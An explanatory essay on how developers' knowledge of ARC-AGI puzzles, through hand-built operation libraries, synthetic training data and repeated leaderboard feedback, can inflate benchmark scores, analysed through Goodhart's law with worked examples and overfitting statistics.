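# Benchmark-specific engineering and Goodhart effects on ARC tasks

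## What ARC tasks test and how designers' knowledge enters a score

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems, and developers usually know in advance what kind of problem it contains. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of small visual puzzles. Each puzzle follows a different rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, tests commercial models on it and runs contests with cash prizes.

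*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top score in the first ARC contest, held in 2020, was 20%. By February 2026, the best commercial model had exceeded 96% on the original version of the benchmark, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). Solvers may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. But developers have also had years to study the puzzles, and to the extent that they built what they learned into their solvers, the higher scores reflect the developers' knowledge rather than the solvers' ability to work out new rules.

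### A puzzle worked by hand

A computer receives each ARC puzzle, or task, as grids of whole numbers that represent colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature task with two-by-two grids. In the table, a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Second example | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
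| Third example | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In the first example, one cell of colour 1 sits on a background of 0, and the output is all 1s. The rule "fill the grid with the one colour that is not 0" fits all three examples and turns the test input into four 8s. The first example also fits the rule that the top-left cell spreads over the grid, but the second example does not, because its top-left cell is 0 and its output is all 4s. Neither the colour 8 nor a coloured cell at the bottom right occurs in the examples, so a solver that only copied earlier answers would fail.

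ARC grids can measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. In the 2019 collection, the median grid was 9 cells high and 10 wide, and tasks had 3.3 examples on average. The solver must produce the whole output grid, with the correct height, width and colour in every cell. An output with even one wrong cell earns no credit. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, and the contests now allow two. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. A random guess has almost no chance of solving a task, since there are 10<sup>100</sup> ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid.

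### Three versions, and who can see the tasks

The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 in the same format. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that combine several interacting rules or require a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, and that resist exhaustive search by computer. Members of the public in their tests took 2.7 minutes per task on average. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple games on a board of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the goal by acting. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) scores players by how few actions they need compared with people playing the same game for the first time.

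Each version has public tasks and two groups of hidden ones.

| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testing one means sending the tasks there. ARC Prize requires those companies to retain no data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage may occur over time. The private set is used only in the contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, where entries run offline. The proportions in the last row are deliberate. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more hidden games than public ones, and its designers limited the overlap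 between the two sets so that developers could learn less from the public games.

### What a solver may know in advance

Every test assumes some knowledge. A person who could not tell an object from its background, for example, could not solve ARC's grid puzzles. Chollet therefore listed the knowledge ARC assumes and kept the list close to what developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke regard as innate in humans or acquired very early. The grid puzzles assume four of these "core knowledge priors".

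The first is objectness. Cells that touch or share a colour form an object, which persists when noise or another object covers part of it, and objects affect one another on contact. The second is goal-directedness, the ability to see an input and an output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line going round obstacles. Chollet thought this one useful but perhaps not necessary. The third is numbers and counting, which covers comparing, sorting, adding and subtracting quantities below about ten. The fourth is basic geometry and topology, which includes symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary. The four don't include language or facts about the world.

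An ARC-specific prior is knowledge that helps on ARC puzzles and goes beyond this list. For example, ARC's designers often hide part of a symmetrical pattern behind a rectangle and ask for the missing piece. Knowing what "symmetrical" means is core knowledge, but knowing to expect this kind of puzzle is ARC-specific and gives a solver a head start over a person who is seeing one for the first time. The distinction is blurry, partly because there is no settled account of what humans know innately. Chollet conceded in 2019 that ARC might not capture the core knowledge priors correctly.

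### How developers can buy skill

Much of Chollet's 2019 paper explains why the head start matters. When a person plays chess well, we infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill another way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but what its builders had learned carried over to little besides similar board games. On this view, intelligence produces skill, but a machine can have a skill that its own intelligence did not produce.

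Developers can therefore "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, in two ways. The first is by supplying prior knowledge. Suppose an engineer solves a question from an IQ test and writes the solution down as a program. The program will answer that question correctly every time, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's", Chollet wrote. He compared the program to the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem.

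Developers can also raise a score with training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and answers a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. Its ability to generalize is tiny and never grows. But if a developer can generate unlimited examples of a task, the table will eventually hold something close to every situation that can arise, and it will perform very well. Its score alone would not distinguish it from a system that had understood the task after ten examples. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence therefore discounts skill by the priors and experience that went into it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a current introduction to the benchmark, likewise concludes that when a system has extensive task-specific knowledge built in, its performance becomes a measure of "the developer's cleverness".

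The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. One could suspect Chollet of moving the goalposts in the same way. He replies that this complaint confuses a process with its output. Researchers displayed intelligence when they created a chess program, but it does not follow that the program has any. Chollet must therefore accept that no score on any single known task can demonstrate intelligence, so he needs to supply a test made of unknown tasks.

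He distinguished two kinds of generalization to clarify what "unknown" means. System-centric generalization is success on situations that are new to the system, even if its developer has seen them. Developer-aware generalization is success on situations that are new to both. Suppose an engineer studies a development set of images and then writes fixed rules for classifying them. The program has not learned from any image, so in the system-centric sense every image is new to it, including those the engineer studied. The developer-aware measure treats the engineer as part of the system, so it counts only errors on images outside the development set.

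ARC aims to test developer-aware generalization, and it uses hidden tasks because developers cannot write rules for puzzles they have not seen. But a hidden puzzle can still closely resemble familiar ones. Chollet raised this objection to CoinRun, a video-game benchmark that tests systems on unseen levels of one game. Developers have the program that generates the levels, so he argued that success shows only local generalization, or robustness to new cases of a familiar kind. He wanted ARC to test broad generalization, which includes situations a system's developers could not have foreseen, but he admitted that he had no measure of how much ARC's evaluation tasks differed from its training tasks. If they differ little, a solver can pass on hidden puzzles with knowledge that its developer extracted from public ones. Chollet acknowledged this danger and predicted that public competitions would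 quickly reveal any shortcut that existed.

### Goodhart's law

Competitions also add pressure, and economists call the effect of pressure on a measure Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

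*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers someone who wants a goal G but cannot observe it, so selects on a proxy M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection itself destroys the statistical link between G and M. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen. For ARC, the goal is general ability at unfamiliar problems and the proxy is the score.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and cannot be avoided. The measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so choosing the highest M partly selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If ability and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a contestant who scores 20 points above the mean will, on average, be only 10 points above it in ability. On ARC, the best of several thousand entries scored on the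 same 100 hidden tasks will lead partly because it happens to suit those tasks.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a measure leads to cases where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Chollet defended the wider meaning of an ARC score by pointing out that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental work. That correlation was observed in people who did not practise, and a solver trained on several hundred thousand ARC-like puzzles is far outside that population.

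Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure, or on something connected with it, rather than selecting by it, and does so without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Similarly, a developer who adds a ready-made operation for one common type of ARC puzzle raises the score without making the solver better at anything else.

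The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. The Foundation wants to learn how general a system is, while a company may want a score to use in its marketing and generate ARC-like training puzzles to get it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report this incentive as a common criticism of AI benchmarks. Nobody has to act in bad faith, because Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which a reward redirects people's efforts, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A prize for the highest score is such a reward. Most of the disputed engineering on ARC is therefore adversarial in their sense, even where the method is causal, because the contestants intervene while the Foundation measures.

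El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how often that gap is extremely large. In what they call the weak case, optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while in the strong case it damages the goal. For ARC, the weak case would be a score that rises while general ability stays the same. Evidence of this would not show the strong case, in which a solver becomes less general as its score rises.

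### Where a designer's knowledge gets in

The knowledge of a solver's designers enters its score most visibly through its library of operations. Many ARC solvers rely on a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose commands suit one kind of problem, and on program search, which tries combinations of commands until one reproduces all the worked examples. A solver with the command "fill the grid with its rarest colour" solves the miniature task above in a single step, because whoever wrote the command had already done the abstraction. Not every DSL departs from the spirit of the test, since Chollet recommended the approach in 2019 and wanted core knowledge hard-coded into the language. The important distinction is whether the commands express general notions such as reflection and containment or the habits of the people who wrote ARC's tasks, though a single command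 can do both.

Designers' knowledge also enters a score through training data, where it is less visible. Chollet tried to prevent this by having people write most tasks by hand, reasoning that if one master program generated them all, a developer could reconstruct it. Developers responded by writing their own generators, and the resulting synthetic tasks reflect their ideas about which rules, shapes and colour changes an ARC puzzle is likely to contain. In test-time training, a model updates its weights on the worked examples of the puzzle it is about to answer. Every solver receives those examples, but Chollet and colleagues noted after the 2024 contest that successful use of the method on ARC-AGI-1 also relied heavily on prior training with large amounts of ARC-like data.

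Scores can also leak information about hidden tasks. Contestants learn a little about the tasks each time they submit an entry and see its score. If they keep the changes that helped, they adapt to the tasks without seeing them, which is called leaderboard overfitting. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) showed live standings only for the semi-private set and scored entries on the private set once, after the contest closed.

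Knowledge may enter a large language model's score without anyone intending it. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, and the public ARC tasks have been on the web since 2019. The Foundation calls success that comes from such dense exposure "knowledge overfitting".

Designers' knowledge can also enter a score through the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes, gives it tools and passes on its answers. A harness may contain advice on how to play, or just tools that happen to suit the games. The Foundation treats both as possible sources of an inflated score on ARC-AGI-3, even when the harness's developer had no access to the hidden games.

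Very little of this is cheating, though stealing hidden tasks or recording them during a test would be. When ARC Prize verifies an entry, it audits the code for anything that logs sensitive information or contacts unknown services, and it can void results and permanently ban offenders. Its policy sets no limit on the computing power or money spent on pretraining a model, and contest entrants may use other people's openly licensed code. The official guide presents DSLs and synthetic puzzles as established approaches, and the winner of the 2025 contest made heavy use of synthetic data. Some cases are less clear. The guide asks developers not to look at the public evaluation tasks during development or keep adjusting a program to its score on them, but anyone can download those tasks for free, and ignoring the request mostly makes the developer's own estimate of the program's performance less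 reliable. The policy also prohibits "targeting our evaluation sets" but doesn't define how much tuning counts as targeting.

ARC Prize checks for the cruder forms of overfitting by comparing an entry's scores on public and semi-private tasks. It accepts a new result only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1 and within 3 on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize tried this on older work, the program that had won in 2020 scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. A newer entry by Ryan Greenblatt, which had a language model write candidate programs, scored 42% and 43%. Some of the older program's drop may be due to easier public tasks, since the ARC-AGI-1 sets were not equally difficult. A more serious weakness is that the comparison detects only knowledge of particular public puzzles. Knowledge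 of how ARC puzzles tend to work raises both scores together, so an entry that depends on it will pass.

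## Hand-written operation libraries

The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 used no machine learning. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", wrote a library of grid operations by hand and a fast search that tried combinations of them. The program solved 20.6% of the hidden tasks. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) compared it with newer systems, including OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and it still outperformed them. Because every operation was written by hand, the designer's contribution is easier to see in this program than in a neural network.

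### How the 2020 winner worked

Wind solved 200 ARC tasks by hand before developing his DSL, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022). Bober-Irizar and Banerjee mention 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, the harder of the two public sets, so the other 100 probably came from the training set. A developer who works through that many puzzles learns which transformations recur and can write a command for each.

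The finished library has 42 functions, or 142 counting their variants separately. The function that erases a colour, for example, has ten variants, one for each colour. Other functions crop a grid, recolour it or fill in the interior of a shape. Every function takes one grid and returns one grid. If Wind had included functions that combine two grids, the search would have to try them on every pair of intermediate results, and the number of pairs grows far too quickly.

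The search applies up to four functions in a row. With 142 choices at each step, there are about 407 million sequences of four. Many produce the same grids (two half turns, for example, give back the original), and the program stores each result only once. That leaves at most about ten million results per puzzle, few enough for an efficient program to check them all.

A small invented puzzle shows the procedure. Each input contains a three-cell shape and two stray cells of colour 5, and the output is only the shape, rotated 180 degrees. Slashes again separate the rows.

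| | First example | Second example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 5 0 0 / 0 2 2 0 / 0 2 0 5 | 3 0 0 5 / 3 3 0 0 / 0 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 4 / 0 5 4 4 |
| Erase colour 5 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 2 2 0 / 0 2 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 / 3 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 4 / 0 0 4 4 |
| Crop to the coloured cells | 2 2 / 2 0 | 3 0 / 3 3 | 0 4 / 4 4 |
| Half turn | 0 2 / 2 2 | 3 3 / 0 3 | 4 4 / 4 0 |
| Correct output | 0 2 / 2 2 | 3 3 / 0 3 | ? |

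The program treats the two example inputs and the test input as one unit, so it applies every operation to all three. It first applies each of the 142 variants to this unit. Erasing colour 7 changes nothing, so the program merges that result with the starting point, while erasing colour 5 gives a new set of grids. The program then applies all 142 variants to each new result, and so on. In this task, erasing colour 5, cropping the grids and giving them a half turn solves the examples. The order matters because the stray cells would keep the frame too large if the program cropped before erasing. After trying all the combinations, the program compares every result with the example outputs. The half-turned grids match in both examples, and the same steps have already produced an answer to the test.

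Several results may match the examples but give different answers to the test. Wind's program ranks such candidates by a rough measure of their complexity and submits the top three, since contestants had three attempts in 2020. When nothing matches exactly, a procedure called the greedy stacker assembles an answer from partial ones. It repeatedly picks the result that agrees with the most cells not yet matched and lays it over those already chosen, like a transparent sheet. This lets it put a shape and its mirror image on the same grid, even though no function in the library takes two grids. The program also standardises the colours in each puzzle and guesses the size of the output before the search begins.

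A rule that fits the examples can still be wrong. Xu, Khalil and Sanner ran Wind's program on 31 puzzles about moving objects. It found a rule that fit the examples for 21 puzzles, but gave the right test answer for only 15. It went through an average of 2.2 million intermediate results on the puzzles it solved. With so many candidates and only a few examples to check them against, some will fit by accident.

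### Public and hidden scores

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran several solvers on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with three attempts at each test input. Their own solver, which also searches a DSL, combines hand-written operations with a neural network.

| | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program | 209 | 160 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 | 2.7 |
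| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's DSL solver | 70 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Xu, Khalil and Sanner's solver | 49 | 10 | 4.9 |

Wind's program solved 40% of the evaluation tasks, about twice its rate on the hidden ones. Its score also dropped much less than the other systems' scores between the training tasks and the harder evaluation tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest this is partly because Wind had designed the language around 100 of those evaluation tasks.

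Wind's work on 100 of the tasks could explain almost all of the gap between the program's score on these 400 tasks and its hidden score. If the program solved all 100, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20%, which is almost exactly its hidden score. It probably missed some of the 100, in which case it did better than 20% on the rest and something else must explain part of the gap. The hidden tasks may have been harder, as Chollet and colleagues believe.

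Other contestants besides Wind may also have learned from the evaluation tasks. In *abstract_reasoning*, Larchenko describes his part of the program that took third place in the same contest. It solved 138 training tasks and 96 evaluation tasks, a ratio of 1.4.

The 20.6% is still a legitimate result, because Wind had not seen the hidden tasks. In Chollet's terms, he and his program together generalized to puzzles that were new to both. But those puzzles came from the same collection as the 200 he drew his library from, and the library was enough to solve only about a fifth of them.

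### What a language can express and what a search can find

Michael Hodel, another developer of ARC solvers, wrote a DSL that covers far more. His arc-dsl comes with a program for each of the 400 public training tasks. It has 160 functions, according to *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, the software company Agemo's account of its work on the benchmark. According to the blog post *arc autoregressive search*, they include rotations and flips as well as general programming tools such as "map", which applies a function to every item in a list, and "filter", which keeps only the items that meet a condition.

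The language therefore covers 100% of the training tasks, but this is not a solver's score. Santilli, in *arc dsl*, notes that Hodel's code does not appear to search for programs at all. Hodel worked out each rule himself and wrote it down, like the engineer in Chollet's IQ-test example. (He also wrote generators that produce new examples of the same puzzles, which other developers use as training data.)

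Actual solvers did much worse. Wind's program solved 52% of the same training tasks. Hodel's ensemble, which pooled several solvers' answers, solved 31 of the 100 hidden tasks.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee distinguish three ways a program search can fail, which help to explain the difference. The language may be unable to express the rule, or may express it only in a program too long for the search to reach. Or the search may find a program that fits the examples but gives the wrong answer to the test. Hodel's language removes the first obstacle for 400 known puzzles, but its large library makes the search harder, because every added function increases the number of possible programs of any given length. Even if each of the 160 functions took only a single grid as input, there would be about 10<sup>22</sup> possible ten-step programs. As an extreme case, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe a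 search through random Python programs. Python can express the solution to every ARC task, but no existing computer could try enough programs to find the right ones by chance.

The designer of a DSL has to choose functions that keep the right programs short. Too few or too specialised functions leave some puzzles unsolvable, and functions that are too elementary make the solutions too long to find. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee consider this choice perhaps the most critical detail of their solver.

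Their results also suggest that the library strongly influences which puzzles a solver can do. Their solver adapts DreamCoder, a system that trains a neural network to predict which functions a puzzle needs and builds new functions out of old ones. It starts from PeARL, a library of 77 operations, including a number adapted from Wind's. The solver's search works quite differently from that of Wind's program, yet Wind's program had also solved 66 of the 70 training tasks that the solver completed. That is 94%, compared with the half of all training tasks that Wind's program solved. GPT-4, which had no such library, solved only 37% of the 70.

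DreamCoder's ability to build its own functions, which might have reduced its dependence on the designers, helped it solve only a few more tasks in this experiment. The neural network almost doubled the number solved in the same time. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that self-made functions added little because PeARL already contained so many powerful ones.

A purpose-built language doesn't guarantee a good score either. A 2026 solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* used its own DSL and solved 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 3.5% of the evaluation tasks. It was much more efficient than brute-force methods, but Wind's program had solved more than ten times as many evaluation tasks six years earlier.

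### Half of the hidden tasks

The best entry in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, but a later analysis found that all the entries together had solved 49%. ARC Prize reported after its 2024 contest that all of these teams had used some variant of brute-force program search, which systematically tries combinations of operations without first working out which are likely to fit.

Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the private tasks might be vulnerable to exhaustive search. If so, scores could reflect computing power more than progress towards general intelligence. They listed this among the main limitations of ARC-AGI-1.

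No single program scored 49%. To do so, it would have needed the libraries of all the successful teams and a way to recognise the right answer among their answers. Hodel's ensemble, which had to choose its answers without knowing which were correct, reached 31%. Luck can't plausibly explain the 49%, since a random guess almost never produces a correct grid. For about half the hidden tasks, at least one team's search could find the answer using the operations in its library.

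I think the emphasis on computing power is only half right, because these programs' operations mattered at least as much.

Wind's search went only four steps deep, but it could reach many answers because each step was large. People who had studied the public puzzles chose those steps, so the 49% also reflects what the contestants had collectively learned about ARC.

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be "less brute-forcible". Chollet and colleagues explain that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks require a single high-level transformation, such as "objects fall down". A library with a command for falling solves such a task in one step. One ARC-AGI-2 task instead requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects in it and place each one in the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects in sequence, and each object's position depends on the previous one. Other tasks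 contain a cue that changes how the rule applies. The grids also tend to be larger and hold more objects.

Longer rules make exhaustive search much harder. With Wind's 142 variants, going from four steps to six raises the number of sequences from 407 million to about 8 trillion. The designers also compared the candidate tasks with one another and eliminated overlaps where a single program would probably solve two of them. This makes an operation written for one public puzzle less likely to solve a hidden one outright.

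Wind's program fell from 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks. Systems based on neural networks fell just as steeply. The winner of the 2024 contest went from 56.0% to 2.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 went from 53.0% to 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. These figures show that ARC-AGI-2 was very hard for every kind of solver in early 2025, but they don't show that it resisted brute force more than other approaches.

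### Does a DSL only state core knowledge?

Designers of DSLs can reply that they are only hard-coding core knowledge, as Chollet recommended. On this view, a command for rotating a grid gives a program no unfair advantage over a person who already knows what rotation is. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee similarly write that powerful operations are "likely to encode core knowledge priors".

The operations in PeARL show where this defence works and where it runs into trouble.

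| Operation | Core knowledge involved | What the command adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or flip a grid | Rotation and symmetry | Very little |
| Fill the holes in an object | Inside and outside | Very little |
| Make objects fall, as in the game Tetris | Objects and contact | The whole rule of some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| Count objects and make a grid of that size | Counting | The idea that a count may set the size of the output |
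| Remove blank space and repeated rows or columns | Comparing and simple geometry | A particular way of tidying a grid |
| Layer objects in order of size | Comparing sizes | Sorting and assembly in a single step |

The defence is convincing for rotation and filling holes but weaker for falling objects. A person knows what falling is but still has to notice that a puzzle is about falling, whereas a program with a command for falling only has to try it. Counting is also on Chollet's list, but nothing there suggests using the number of objects in one picture to set the size of another, which someone who had looked at many ARC puzzles would think of.

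Almost any of these commands can be broken down into core notions, so it is hard to object to any one in isolation. The ARC-specific knowledge lies mainly in choosing which combinations get a command, which matters a lot when a search can take only a few steps. For example, PeARL has no command for the outline of an object, so DreamCoder constructed one by drawing a border around the object twice and keeping the overlap with the original image. A designer who had noticed that outlines are common in ARC could have shortened the search by adding a command for them. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee developed PeARL partly by analysing Wind's language and sorting ARC tasks into types. They also think a dedicated algorithm would handle puzzles with a missing piece of a pattern much more effectively. Such an algorithm would clearly be an ARC-specific prior.

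If a library captures core concepts, a solver should be able to use them in unfamiliar puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) tests this with groups of new puzzles in the ARC format. Each group focuses on one basic concept, such as being inside or outside something, and presents it in different ways and at different levels of abstraction. A program that solved one puzzle because its library had a convenient command may fail on the next, while a person who understands the concept should solve most of the group.

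In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, researchers ran the first- and second-place programs from the 2020 contest on all the ConceptARC puzzles. People did substantially better than either program. This is evidence against the claim that the libraries had captured the concepts, but it isn't conclusive, since a program may have the right operations and still fail because the solution takes too many steps. The researchers doubted that similar search methods would come close to human performance even with many more operations.

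Wind said of his own entry, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A member of the second-place team thought that none of the 914 teams had found a satisfying solution from an AI point of view.

### AlexNot

In 2026 Nicky Case and Nora Danger returned to program search without neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their solver, AlexNot, uses evolutionary search rather than enumerating every short program. It repeatedly alters candidate programs and favours the better ones. Case and Danger judge a program by how well it compresses the examples, so a good program is short and makes few errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search towards promising changes. AlexNot produces a range of possible answers and estimates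 how probable each one is.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, or 16 of 120 tasks. It needed 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. The winner of the 2025 contest, a neural system called NVARC, cost about $0.20 per task, according to Chollet and colleagues.

Case and Danger describe their score as on a par with the top three in that contest, where the third-place entry scored 12.64%. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because it was tested on public tasks, which anyone can study, while the contest entries were scored on private ones. Wind's program did twice as well on public evaluation tasks as on hidden ones.

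Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the hidden tasks of the Kaggle leaderboard, while NVARC alone had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%. The higher score suggests that AlexNot solves some hidden tasks that NVARC misses. However, the two scores may come from different hidden sets, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of AlexNot's contribution.

Case and Danger write that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, but from these results, a well-guided search that uses little compute can evidently still solve some of those that remain. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on another symbolic solver, describes a similar result by a developer named Dyachenko. A language model wrote initial programs in a small DSL, and an evolutionary search called a genetic algorithm then improved them without further help from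 the model. On 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model's programs solved two and the genetic algorithm solved four more.

Case and Danger also try to show that their approach is not limited to ARC. A version called AlexNot-ODE looks for differential equations in small, noisy sets of measurements. They report that it rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This is better evidence against benchmark-specific engineering than another ARC score would be, because knowledge of ARC puzzles doesn't help find such equations.

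But AlexNot-ODE's success supports the generality of the search more than that of the library. Searching for a short program that fits the data can work in both fields, whereas AlexNot's commands for grids and coloured objects are of no use in writing equations, so AlexNot-ODE needs its own building blocks. The result does not show how much of the 13.33% comes from pattern-matchers that happen to suit ARC.

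Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, which is now far behind on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reported a score of 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system that achieved this score also solves puzzles by constructing and testing programs, but a language model writes them.

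## Hidden tasks reused for four years

Wind's 20.6% and every later contest record on ARC-AGI-1 were set on the same 100 private tasks. The 2020 Kaggle contest, the 2022 and 2023 ARCathons, and ARC Prize 2024 all used them. Nobody outside the organizing teams saw the tasks, but entrants saw their scores while they were still improving their programs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 such scores by the end of 2024, and called this "a significant risk of overfitting". The estimate is rough and may be low, since 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some of these may not have produced a score.

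### How a score leaks information

Suppose a team's program solves 30 of the 100 hidden tasks and would solve 30% of any other tasks of the same kind. The team makes a change that helps with some puzzles and hurts with others, leaving the program no better overall. If the change affects two of the hidden tasks, and the program is equally likely to gain or lose each one, the score rises by two points a quarter of the time, falls by two points a quarter of the time, and stays the same half the time.

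If the team keeps the change when the score rises and undoes it when it doesn't, each attempt adds half a point on average. After 20 attempts, the team can expect a score of about 40%, but the program would still solve about 30% of 100 fresh tasks.

The changes the team kept were the ones that suited these 100 tasks. If the hidden set contains more symmetry puzzles than usual, for example, the team will tend to keep changes that favour symmetry. The team has done nothing improper, and it may sincerely believe that its program has improved.

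Teams can also probe the set on purpose, and Chollet and colleagues mention that teams may infer features of the tasks "implicitly or explicitly". For example, a team could submit an entry that skips every task with a large grid. The points lost would equal the number of large-grid tasks that its program can solve.

### How much luck can add

Luck inflates the top score even if nobody adapts to the feedback. A score on 100 tasks only estimates a program's true success rate, the share it would solve of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a true rate p and n tasks, the standard error, or the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3 and n = 100, this is about 4.6 percentage points.

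If 100 teams each enter a program with a true rate of 30%, and their luck is independent, their average score will be close to 30%. But the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the leader's expected score is more than 11 points too high. This inflation from selecting the top score is an example of regressional Goodhart. With 10,000 entries, the expected excess is 3.85 standard errors, or about 18 points, which gives the leader an expected score of 48%. Having 100 times as many entries adds only about six points, because larger deviations quickly become rarer.

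Real entries are not independent. Teams borrow from one another's published code, and their programs tend to solve and fail the same tasks. In the extreme case, 10,000 copies of one program would all get the same score, and choosing the highest would produce no excess. If the scores of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that entries share moves all their scores together and only the luck they don't share can put one ahead.

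| Equally able entries | Expected excess if independent | If correlation is 0.6 | If correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 14.9 points | 9.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 17.7 points | 11.2 points | 5.6 points |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for ImageNet, another well-known benchmark. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 programs that classify ImageNet photographs. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Independent mistakes would have produced 62%, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. ARC entries that are small variations on one published program are probably more alike than that.

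Differences in ability reduce the effect further. If only a handful of programs are good enough to lead, luck among the thousands of weaker entries hardly matters.

Selection for luck therefore can't explain most of the progress on the private tasks. The best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to 55.5% in 2024, a gain of about 35 points, and picking the luckiest of even 10,000 independent entries would yield only half of that. But luck could easily have affected the order of the prizewinners. In 2024, the second and third place programs both scored 40%, and the fourth and fifth both scored 37%. That three-point gap is smaller than the standard error of any one of those scores.

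### What theory can guarantee

The table assumes that teams don't react to their scores, but in the example of the 20 changes, one team gained ten points from feedback alone. Mania and colleagues give the general rates. If somebody chooses k programs without looking at the test results, the errors in their scores on n tasks are at most of the order of √(log k / n). If each program may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow to the order of √(k/n). For 10,000 scores and 100 tasks, this second bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because every score lies between 0 and 1.

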